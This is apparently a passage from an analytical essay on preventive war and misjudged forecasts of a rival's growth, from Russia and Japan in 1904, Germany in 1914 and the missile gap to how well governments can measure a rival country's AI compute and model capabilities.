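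The fourth result implies that a study that pools many wars to test whether fighting leads to settlement will mix conflicts in which learning helps with conflicts in which it hurts. Two strong, opposite effects could then average out to a weak one.

### Russia and Japan in 1904

Fearon treated the Russo-Japanese War as a case of private information because Japan could not convince Russia of its army's quality. But Japan also expected Russia to become much stronger in the region. Streich and Levy consider the private information and the expected power shift together in *Information, Commitment, and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905*.

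Russia's army was far larger than Japan's, but most of it was thousands of miles away in Europe. The overland route to the Far East was the Trans-Siberian Railway, a single track with a gap at Lake Baikal, where troops and supplies had to cross by ferry or over the ice. Japanese leaders believed that once Russia completed and improved the line, it could send a much bigger force to Manchuria and keep it supplied. Japan's chance of winning would then fall.

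Russia could do little about this by making promises. In 1902 it had agreed to withdraw its troops from Manchuria in three stages, but it stopped after the first. Even a sincere Russian government could not have bound itself to respect a deal over Korea once the railway could carry an army to impose a different one.

Private information made the problem worse. Russia could have tried to prevent an attack through concessions, such as giving Japan a free hand in Korea, but its leaders were too sure of winning to think concessions necessary. It is less clear whether a better-informed Russia could have kept the peace this way. It would have had to give up something that it could not easily take back, such as the naval base at Port Arthur.

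The war only partly fits the results of Wolford and colleagues. It ended after nineteen months in a negotiated peace, and Japan dropped its demand that Russia pay for the war. Russia had more to learn from the fighting than Japan did, and it learned that its declining rival was stronger than it had thought, which makes a settlement easier. Japan was already convinced of the danger from Russian growth before the war, so it had little to learn about that by fighting.

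Japan's forecast was also broadly right. Russia finished the line around the lake during the war and kept reinforcing, and by the summer of 1905 it had the larger army in Manchuria. But revolution at home gave Russia a reason to make peace, and Japan was running short of men and money. Under the treaty, Japan took over Port Arthur and the southern part of Russia's railway in Manchuria. A declining state should want terms like these, because they reduced what Russia could do with its later strength.

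### When a strong state and a weak one both expect to succeed

In February 2022 most analysts expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly. Russia was about five times as strong by a widely used index of material capabilities. Ukraine fought anyway, and two years later the war had reached a stalemate. Debs wants to explain why such unequal states go to war and how both can reasonably hope to succeed.

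A common explanation is that the weaker state can't trust the stronger one to stop at its first demand. In a model by the political scientist Todd Sechser, the weaker state therefore fights to gain a reputation for toughness. Debs thinks this argument relies too heavily on the assumption that the weaker state considers future disputes more likely than its opponent does. Under standard models of reputation, the stronger state would have more reason to care about looking tough because it has more commitments around the world.

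In Debs's own model, state A makes an offer to state B in each of two periods, and B accepts or fights. A round of fighting either ends the contest or leaves both states able to continue, and it is more likely to end the contest when their capabilities are very unequal. A can revise its terms in period 2, and will demand more if B has shown weakness by accepting a poor offer.

B can see the later demands coming and ask for more at the start, so this lack of trust isn't a convincing cause of war. The danger comes from A's strength, because a strong state expects to win a decisive victory that would spare it any further concessions. It therefore makes harsh offers and accepts the risk of war. Its motive resembles that of a state fighting a preventive war, although B isn't growing stronger.

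Both states can be optimistic if neither knows the other's capabilities or resolve (its willingness to bear the costs of fighting). The strong state hopes its enemy lacks the means to survive the first battle. The weak state knows it has the means and hopes its enemy lacks the resolve to carry on. These hopes concern different things, so both can be reasonable at the outset, even though at least one state will be disappointed. If the weak state survives the first battle, the strong state makes a generous offer if its own resolve is low and a harsher one if its resolve is high.

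Survival can therefore win B better terms. But in the example with border battles, it could rule out a deal, because holding its ground was evidence that B would later become too strong. So a rival's success in battle may lead to negotiations if its power isn't growing, and to a longer war if it is.

Debs applies the model to the Pacific War of 1941 to 1945. Japan could not match American industry, but it could hope that the United States would tire of a long war. Power was also shifting against Japan. Its oil reserves were shrinking under an American embargo, and the United States was building a much larger fleet, so Japan had reason to fight in 1941 even if it did not underestimate American resolve. Debs's argument may explain why Japanese leaders thought the war was worth the risk, but not by itself why they started it that year.

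The distinction between capabilities and resolve also affects what a test of these theories can show. According to Debs, an earlier model by Fearon and Jin implies that untrustworthy promises cause war when states are uncertain about capabilities, but not when they are uncertain about resolve. Fey and Ramsay similarly found that states can reach a bargain more easily when they are uncertain about costs than when they are uncertain about strength.

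### Laboratory tests

Researchers can rarely separate the effects of private information from those of a commitment problem in historical cases, but in a laboratory they can add or remove either one. Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, studied both mechanisms with experiments and cases from East Asia, and published the experimental work in 2017 as *Rationalist Experiments on War*.

In the experimental game, player A demands part of a prize and player B can accept or fight. The game has two stages, and A is stronger in the second. Depending on the treatment, A either has to keep its original demand in the second stage (enforcement) or can raise it (no enforcement).

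For example, suppose that the prize is 100, and that in the first stage B expects 60 from a war that costs it 20. With enforcement, A can demand 60 and leave B with 40, which is as much as B would get by fighting. If B's expected winnings from a war fall to 30 in the second stage, fighting is then worth only 10 to it. Without enforcement, A can therefore raise its demand to 90, and B may do better by fighting at the start. (These figures are not from the experiment.)

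Quek also varied what players knew about the costs of fighting. When information was public, both knew that a fight would cost each of them the same amount, but when it was private, they could not be sure of the other player's cost.

Removing enforcement sharply increased conflict, as the theory predicts. Private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. The increase is evidence that a commitment problem can lead real people, not just the perfectly rational players in a model, to fight when they could all gain from a deal. But the participants were bargaining over small sums, so the experiment can't show how often governments would behave the same way.

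The result for private information is limited because Quek varied uncertainty about costs, which in theory is the easier kind to overcome, and not uncertainty about present military strength. Players also had no doubt about the shift itself, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when they are unsure how strong a rival will become or when. And if the lack of enforcement was already causing many fights, there were fewer peaceful bargains left for private information to disrupt.

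*The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), an earlier experiment by Dustin Tingley, instead varied the probability that players would meet again. The players divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed. A greater chance of meeting again led to more wasteful conflict, as Tingley's model had predicted, although in many other games it helps people cooperate because they can punish cheating later.

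The two-period example shows why. If the rising state's chance of winning will go from 0.2 to 0.9, the declining state attacks only when the chance of a second period is above 50%. It attacks if a second period is certain, but keeps the peace if the chance is 40%, because it will probably never have to face the stronger rival.

Quek varied the strength of the commitment problem by changing whether the rules enforced the first deal, and Tingley varied it by changing how much the future mattered. Both experiments support the same basic mechanism. Tingley's players were uncertain about the future, but only about whether there would be another round, and they knew the odds. To come closer to a real arms race, an experimenter would have to hide the size or date of the shift, tell only some players the truth, and see whether the others attacked.

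## Wrong forecasts of a rival's growth in 1914 and the 1950s

Experimenters tell laboratory players the odds, but governments have to estimate them. A government that goes to war over a wrong forecast may have judged poor evidence well and been unlucky, or it may have judged the evidence badly. Bargaining models allow for the first kind of error but usually not the second.

### Unlucky forecasts and biased ones

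In the two-period example with shared ignorance, if the evidence supports a 60% chance of the large shift, the declining state attacks, because its threshold is 50%. There is a 40% chance that the rival would have stayed weak, in which case the war is a mistake. The decision to attack is still sound, because the state expects 1.5 from war and only 1.44 from peace.

If the evidence supports only a 30% chance but the declining state's generals read it as 60%, the state attacks as before. Seven out of ten of these wars are now mistaken, and peace would have been worth 1.62 on average.

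States in the models start with the right odds and revise them correctly as they learn more. Any one of their forecasts can be wrong, but over many cases they don't err more in one direction than the other, whereas a biased government keeps erring in the same direction. In principle, historians could test for bias by checking whether rivals rose fast about six times in ten when a government put the chance at 60%. They can seldom do this, because governments rarely write down such numbers or face the same decision often enough. They have to look for other signs of bias, such as officials ignoring evidence they had, or estimates that supported what the estimators wanted to buy.

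The models also usually assume that two states with the same information agree. Suppose instead that both have seen the same evidence, but the declining state puts the chance of a large shift at 70% and the rising state at 30%. The declining state expects 1.38 from peace, so it attacks. If it shared its rival's estimate, it would expect 1.62 and keep the peace. Inspections and costly signals can't help because the rising state has no secret to reveal.

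A bet on the rising state's growth may not prevent war, because the rising state could break its promise to pay once it was strong. It should be willing to promise a large payment, since it thinks it will probably stay weak and not have to pay.

More evidence will help the two sides agree only if they interpret it the same way. If one government thinks a new railway is for moving troops and the other thinks it is for moving grain, extending it will alarm the first government, and the second will not understand why.

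### What German leaders expected of Russia

After losing to Japan in 1905, Russia rebuilt its army, and its "Great Programme" of rearmament became law in the summer of 1914. Russian military power was set to grow by 40% over three years, according to the political scientist Jack Snyder in Good Authority's *Five lessons for China about 'peaceful rise' from 1914* (2014). French loans were paying for railways towards the German frontier, and Russian planners hoped to assemble most of the army in about eighteen days instead of a month.

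The railways mattered at least as much as the extra men. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, and it planned to beat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still gathering its troops. The plan would fail if Russia could assemble its army almost as fast as Germany.

Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, had been pressing for war for some time. According to the record in German History in Documents and Images' *The War Council (December 1912)*, he said at a meeting with the Kaiser that month, "I consider a war inevitable—the sooner, the better." He also warned that the army's position would keep getting worse, because Germany's limited finances let its opponents arm faster. According to an account by the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, reproduced in Roads to the Great War's *Now all roads lead to France and heavy is the tread* (2021),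 Moltke told him in May 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that he did not know how he would deal with it then. For the moment, Moltke said, Germany was "still more or less a match" for its enemies.

The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was just as gloomy about the long run. His secretary, Kurt Riezler, wrote in his diary in early July, "The future belongs to Russia, which grows and grows" (quoted in Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, *New Light on 1914*, 2017).

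These forecasts were based on concrete Russian plans. The army programme had a budget and a timetable, and the railways were under construction. If anything, German planners underestimated how fast Russia could already move. Two Russian armies entered East Prussia in mid-August 1914, about two weeks after Russia mobilised.

In August 1914 a smaller German force destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg, and by 1915 Russian troops were short of shells and rifles. Russia had always had enough men, but a much larger army would have needed more officers, guns and ammunition, which Russia struggled to supply. So the Germans were roughly right about the growth of Russia's army and railways, but they probably overestimated what Russia could do with them. The evidence can't settle this because the war cut Russia's expansion programme short, and three more years of peace might have given Russia time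 to fill its arsenals.

The pessimism is also odd because German officers thought little of the Russian army as it then was. Lambi reports in *Epilogue Conclusions* that in 1914 they judged that it lacked confidence and that the French army had poor morale and training. Yet they expected a few years of spending to turn one of these armies into an opponent that Germany could not face.

Stephen Schuker, a historian in the debate that Jervis and colleagues published, adds that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. He calls the threat hypothetical and thinks German leaders engaged in worst-case thinking, even paranoia. Jervis disagrees and thinks it was reasonable for Germany to worry about its fate after Russia rearmed. Fearon's theory supports Jervis here, because a declining state can have reason to fight even if it does not expect an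 attack. But Schuker's objection still matters, because the more uncertain Russia's later demands were, the weaker the case was for a war that Bethmann Hollweg himself expected to overturn everything that existed.

### Whether the forecast led Germany to war

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that fear of Russian growth influenced German policy. They disagree about whether German leaders wanted a war with Russia or only risked one. The political scientist Dale Copeland describes the disagreement as two rankings of what Germany wanted in the summer of 1914. He holds the first and attributes the second to the historian Marc Trachtenberg.

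| Germany's preference | Copeland | Trachtenberg, as Copeland describes him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continental war with Austria's support | War confined to the Balkans |
| 2 | War confined to the Balkans | Negotiated peace |
| 3 | Negotiated peace | No change |
| 4 | No change | Continental war with Austria's support |
| 5 | Continental war alone | Continental war alone |

Under the first ranking, Germany fought a preventive war in the strict sense, because no deal on offer could have satisfied it. Under the second, it gambled that the war would stay small, but the war spread.

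Copeland relies on two puzzles. Germany restrained Austria in the Balkan crisis of 1912 and 1913, when German preparations were incomplete, but urged it on against Serbia in July 1914. On 1 August, Germany declared war on Russia, weeks before it expected major fighting with the Russian army and while Austria and Russia could still have reached a settlement. Copeland thinks the aim was to prevent that settlement. According to an admiral's diary for that day, when Moltke heard that France might stay out, he remarked that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well.

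Both puzzles have other possible answers. In June 1914 an assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne, so Austria had a much stronger reason to fight than in 1912. Germany, in turn, had more to fear from letting down its only reliable ally. The German war plan also required an attack through Belgium within days, which would explain the hurry, though not why Germany declared war on Russia first.

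Some of Copeland's evidence on Bethmann Hollweg is thin. Riezler's diary records him as saying on 8 July that if war did not come, Germany would "still" have the prospect of splitting its opponents. Copeland infers from "still" that this was the chancellor's second choice. The inference rests on that one word, and some historians suspect that Riezler later rewrote his entries for July 1914.

Bethmann Hollweg seems less eager for war in *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969), which also relies on Riezler's diary. In this account, he feared Russian growth but took a "calculated risk", backing a local war in the hope of dividing Russia from France. Trachtenberg similarly cites Bethmann Hollweg's statement to the Prussian ministers on 30 July that every government wanted peace but that control had been lost. The historians Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte go further and deny that he was thinking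 of preventive war at all.

Bethmann Hollweg's own admission counts against them. In February 1918 he said that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", and that the soldiers had told him Germany could still fight without being defeated in 1914 but not two years later. He said this after more than three years of war, when it suited him to blame the army, but his account agrees with what Moltke was saying before the war.

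Moltke's own position is clearer, although his widow edited his letters heavily and his son burned most of his papers in 1945. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, uses other archives to show that he pressed for war persistently and had more influence than earlier historians allowed. Moltke (1914), in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, urged the chancellor to mobilise, though in the same memorandum he predicted that war would ruin European civilisation for decades.

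The forecast of Russian growth fits both rankings, so it can't settle the argument. If Russia would not be ready until 1917, Germany had a reason to fight in 1914 and Russia had a reason to give way. Jagow drew both conclusions in a letter to his ambassador in London on 18 July. He wrote that in a few years Russia would have its fleet and strategic railways and would crush Germany by numbers. It was not ready yet, so he hoped the conflict would stay local. He did not want a preventive war, but if a fight came, Germany must not run away from it.

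This letter describes a government that has become less careful to avoid war because of a forecast. The forecast probably explains why German leaders accepted a risk in 1914 that they had refused in 1912. It explains less well why the gamble failed, which happened because Russia refused to back down while it was weak.

### Everyone's favourite year

The models predict that a rising state will make concessions to buy time, but Russia did not. Some French generals were as keen as Moltke to fight soon. General de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, wrote on 30 July that strategically France would never find a better occasion.

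Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, calls this the paradox of 1914 and argues that it shows the limits of rationalist explanations and the bargaining theory of war. In a contest between two sides, if Germany's chance of winning was going to fall by 1917, Russia and France's chance was going to rise by the same amount, so they should have wanted to wait.

Alliances are part of Snyder's answer. Russia and France were sure of each other in 1914, but each worried that it might face Germany alone in a later crisis. A hypothetical example shows how this could make both sides prefer to fight in 1914. Suppose Russia has a 50% chance of winning in 1914 with French help, and by 1917 its chance will be 70% with French help and 30% without. If Germany is 90% sure that France will still fight in 1917, it puts Russia's chance that year at 66% and prefers to fight in 1914. If Russia is only 40% sure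 of France, it puts its own chance in 1917 at 46%, so it also prefers 1914.

The two governments in this example hold different beliefs about an ally without either reasoning badly. Russia may know something about French politics that Germany doesn't, or they may read the same politics differently. Snyder's other explanations involve bias. All the continental armies planned to attack at once because they believed attacking was the best defence, but he thinks each would have done better to stay on the defensive. He attributes their choice to professional soldiers' taste for decisive offensives, weak civilian control over war plans, and nationalism.

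Van Evera (1984) had made a similar argument about a "cult of the offensive", in which Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win quickly, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage. If so, this bias also led German leaders to overestimate the danger from the Russian growth they forecast, because a larger army is much less of a threat to a country that can hold it off from trenches. But not all German officers shared the bias. Moltke had predicted in 1905 that a war against France alone would be long and exhausting, and parts of the General Staff thought that the plan to surround the French army could not work.

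Copeland sees little paradox here. In his view, France and Russia preferred war in 1914 to war later, but preferred peace to both. They welcomed the timing only once they believed Germany had made war unavoidable, and most of the French enthusiasm dates from the last days of July. This is a good point, because thinking 1914 a better year to fight than 1917 is no reason to fight if peace is available. But Castelnau had told the British in early 1913 that he favoured war at once. Schuker's explanation is that preventive thinking in France and Russia was mostly confined to soldiers, who had far less power there than in Germany.

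### The bomber gap

In the 1950s American leaders also expected a rival to overtake them, and this time they were badly wrong. The Soviet Union displayed a new long-range jet bomber, which NATO called the Bison, at air shows in Moscow. According to a widely repeated account, ten Bisons flew over the crowd in July 1955, circled out of sight and returned with eight more, so observers counted 28.

Analysts combined such sightings with assumptions about how quickly Soviet factories could expand. By 1956, American projections put the Soviet heavy bomber force at up to 700 or 800 by about 1960. The Soviet Union had fewer than 200 by then, while the United States had about 1,700 bombers that could reach Soviet targets, some of them from bases abroad.

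From July 1956 the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, photographed several Soviet bomber bases. The photographs showed far fewer Bisons than the projections implied, and the estimates came down over the next two years. By then Congress had already given the US Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower requested.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik. American intelligence agencies then tried to predict how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have in 1961.

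| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected in 1961 |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500, or by 1962 at the latest |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| August 1960 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100, though the Air Force held out for at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25, though the Air Force held out for about 50 |

The last drop in the estimates came largely from satellite photographs. The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, and by the summer of 1961 later ones had photographed most of the places where missiles could be and shown hardly any. The Soviet Union probably had no more than about half a dozen working launch pads. Its first missile was huge and took many hours to prepare, so Soviet leaders had built very few and were waiting for a better one.

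Part of this was honest error. The early estimates described what Soviet industry could build if it tried, which was not unreasonable after Sputnik. Analysts also had little evidence, since U-2 flights had covered only part of the country and ended in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot one down. The first Soviet atomic bomb had also surprised American agencies.

The disagreement between the armed services looks more like bias. They had much the same evidence, yet the Air Force, which wanted money for bombers and ICBMs, kept producing the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, produced the lowest. Honest differences of opinion would not match the services' budget interests so closely. New evidence narrowed the disagreement, but even after the satellite photographs the Air Force's figure was at least twice anyone else's.

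High estimates of Soviet forces also benefited aircraft and missile manufacturers, who stood to win contracts, and Eisenhower's political opponents. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, used the supposed bomber and missile gaps to attack Eisenhower, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, but he could not explain why in public without revealing what the spy planes had seen. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no gap, and the White House quickly denied his statement.

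In the mid-1960s, however, when analysts still remembered the missile gap, American intelligence agencies repeatedly underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build.

### Why Khrushchev exaggerated

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to keep the estimates high by claiming that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. His son Sergei later recalled asking him how he could say that when the country had only two or three. According to Sergei, Khrushchev answered that the important thing was to make the Americans believe it.

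In the two-period example, a fast-rising state does better by appearing to rise slowly. Khrushchev could hope to gain from looking strong because he claimed to have the missiles already. A rival that believed him had a reason to hold back, whereas one that expected him to have the missiles in three years would have had a reason to attack now. The bluff also gave him leverage when he tried to push the Western powers out of Berlin from 1958 onwards.

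It worked badly, because it helped persuade the United States to build far more missiles than the Soviet Union had. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by attacking first. Many historians think this exposed weakness was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

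Accurate figures also carried some risk. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, White House aides sketched a small surprise attack that might destroy most Soviet nuclear forces on the ground. They could consider such a plan only because those forces had turned out to be so small. Kennedy never ordered the attack.

### Why the United States armed and did not attack

In theory, the United States had the standard motive for preventive war in the late 1950s, because it was far stronger than the Soviet Union and expected to lose its lead within a few years. Some American officers had argued for war on these grounds earlier in the decade, and in 1953 Eisenhower wondered in a private memorandum whether a duty to future generations might require it. By the end of 1954, his government's official policy ruled out preventive war.

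The simplest explanation for why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union is the destruction it expected. Even a successful American attack might have left enough Soviet bombers to destroy several cities, and Soviet forces could have devastated Western Europe. When war would be this destructive, a state might not attack even if it wrongly forecasts a huge shift in power.

The United States could also reduce the danger from the expected shift. A Soviet lead was feared mainly because missiles might destroy American bombers on the ground, so the Air Force kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes. The United States would also soon have missiles in submarines and underground silos, which would be hard to destroy in a surprise attack. Even pessimists expected the gap to last only a few years, so it was a weak reason to go to war.

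Germany had, or believed it had, less room to respond in this way. The historian Niall Ferguson, whom Trachtenberg quotes, points out that Germany was spending only about 3.5% of its national income on its armed forces on the eve of the war. It could have afforded more, he says, but its politics and tax system kept it from spending more. In the late 1950s the United States was spending about 10%. If Ferguson is right, German leaders forecast their own decline partly because they assumed they could not raise military spending.

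A wrong forecast of a rival's growth can help cause that growth. Kennedy sped up missile production in early 1961, before satellite images had shown how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and the Soviet Union eventually responded with a large build-up of its own.

### Wrong forecasts that nobody studies

Two cases can't show how often wrong forecasts lead to war, and historians' choice of cases makes the frequency harder to estimate. Suppose that a hundred governments overestimate a rival's growth and five of them attack. If researchers write about all five wars but only five of the peaceful cases, half the cases in the literature end in war, ten times the true rate. The faulty estimates of Iraqi weapons before 2003 led to several official inquiries. A wrong forecast that has no serious consequences rarely gets one, and the missile gap is famous mainly because it influenced American spending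 and perhaps an election.

Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting cases before looking at how they ended, as Bas and Coe did with nuclear programmes. But a war also prevents researchers from learning whether the forecast behind it was wrong. Nobody can know how strong the Russian army would have been in 1917 if Germany had waited, whereas the United States could count Soviet missiles by satellite in 1961 because the two countries were still at peace.

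## How well a rival's AI lead can be measured

Satellites, which ended fears of a missile gap, can also photograph AI data centres. But to estimate how much AI would help a rival in a war, a government needs more than a count of the rival's chips. It also has to judge, with less evidence at each step, what the rival's models can do, how fast they are improving, and how useful those abilities would be in battle.

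Most of the public evidence is about China and comes from Western observers. Intelligence agencies presumably know more than outside researchers, but *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, could only express the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's computing power.

### Computing power

AI data centres use a lot of electricity and have to get rid of the heat. Cottier and Bye (2026) used this to estimate the size of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They wrote *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

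For *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI bought satellite images of a campus and counted the cooling units. The type, size and number of these units indicate how much heat a building can shed, and therefore how much power its computers can draw. The estimate for four buildings came to 286 megawatts. Other buildings on the campus looked nearly identical but had so few cooling towers that they probably hold no powerful AI chips. To judge whether a building was running, the researchers looked for water vapour above the towers, the coloured smears that moving fans leave in an image, and cars parked outside.

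No photograph shows the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred the types from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. Epoch AI also assumes that about 76% of the racks are full, the reported rate for the whole district. The estimated total performance equals that of about 81,000 H100s, chips made by the American company Nvidia. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000.

The top of that range is about four times the bottom, the same spread as in the American armed services' missile estimates of August 1960. But the largest site in the world, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity, and even the top of the range is only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. An outsider can therefore know which country has the bigger site while still being quite unsure of a site's exact size.

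Estimates of a rival's computing power can miss sites that researchers haven't found and misjudge the capacity of those they have. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Only three are in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. TechSpot reports that some facilities appear in no news story, rumour or database, and that fan speed alone can change a capacity estimate by a factor of two.

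Two ChinaTalk analysts estimated China's total AI computing power using different methods, without sharing their numbers until both had finished. One added up chip shipments, domestic production, reported smuggling and rented Western computing power, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much computing power China's AI services need and got 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, though ChinaTalk warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

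Smuggled chips are one likely source of error. Epoch AI estimates that, excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Researchers have a fair idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* describes the rented amount as unknown, because cloud providers don't publish it. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November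 2026). The licences may give American officials a better figure.

A data center's size doesn't show what it is used for, and one that is training a new model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the world's top AI developers, and even for them Epoch has to estimate how much computing power goes to research, training and serving customers.

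### What the models can do

Outsiders can measure released models directly by testing them. This is easiest with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

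1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI (2026) fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), weighting five fields equally. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek's model scored 800 and the best American model tested, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

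On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, the lag was only about two months. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, and the list included private tests, which developers can't easily train their models to pass. The two models scored close together on a published mathematics test (97% against 100%) but far apart on CAISI's private software test (44% against 78%).

Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In a separate comparison, it finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A Mozilla report also gave a figure of four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

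Other sources express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed". *China narrowing AI gap with US*, in the state newspaper China Daily (2026), put it at around 3% in October.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
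| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, spring 2026 | 8 months |
| Business Today, on Stanford's index | Best models, March 2026 | 2.7% |
| China Daily | Best models, October 2026 | About 3% |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. A 3% lead can be large or small depending on the test, and every good model scores close to 100% on an easy test. But the sources differ on which country has led. In Stanford's report, the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, while in Epoch's index every leading model since 2023 has been American.

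In March 2026, SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* compared several measurement methods and found gaps of 1.4% to 6.8%. It also found that developers' own scores run about five percentage points too high, an error larger than most of those gaps. The error did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

### One model, two verdicts

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. It beat the newest American models in a test of front-end coding, which means building the part of software that users see. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the new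 gap at a couple of weeks.

A week later, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published a test of the same model's hacking ability. In one benchmark, a model must build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a wide margin of error for the model's overall hacking score, which rests on the first benchmark alone.

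Both verdicts may be right, because they concern different skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) finds a smaller difference, in the opposite direction, for another Chinese model, which it puts about six months behind in general but only about four months behind in hacking. An official who asks how far China lags therefore needs to specify the task.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain the poor hacking results. Distillation should work best for skills the stronger model displays often. American companies block many requests for attack code, so there may be less of it to copy. If this is right, a distilled model will do better on everyday tests than at some skills a military would care about.

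### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can get at. Companies also have models that they have not released, and how long they keep them back affects the apparent gap:

actual lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the measured lag is seven months. If American companies hold their models back for four months before release and Chinese companies for one, the actual lag is ten months. If American companies hold theirs back for one month and Chinese companies for six, the actual lag is two months. Each government would know its own companies' delay but would have to guess the delay in the other country.

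On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt.

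This looked like a sudden leap to outsiders because they had not seen the work that led up to it. They learned of it when OpenAI chose to publish. The model was unreleased, so no public ranking of American and Chinese models could have included it. A state with a similar model could have kept its proofs secret and used the model for something else.

Even a model that some outsiders can test may be hard to assess. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

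An attacker must both find flaws and exploit them. Exploitation is easier to score, because testers can give every model the same known flaws and see how far it gets. When CAISI did this, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. Discovery is harder to score because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws the world's software contains. A long list of discoveries could mean that a model is exceptionally good at finding flaws or that its owner paid for a very thorough search.

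In this one skill, a single model moved the frontier by seven months, which is also the average American lead over China in Epoch's index.

American and Chinese testers also don't have equal access. CAISI can download Chinese models and run them on its own servers. It tested American models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, while the public gets versions that refuse more requests. A Chinese tester limited to the public versions would underestimate what the models can do for their owners, and could not test Mythos Preview unless it was given access.

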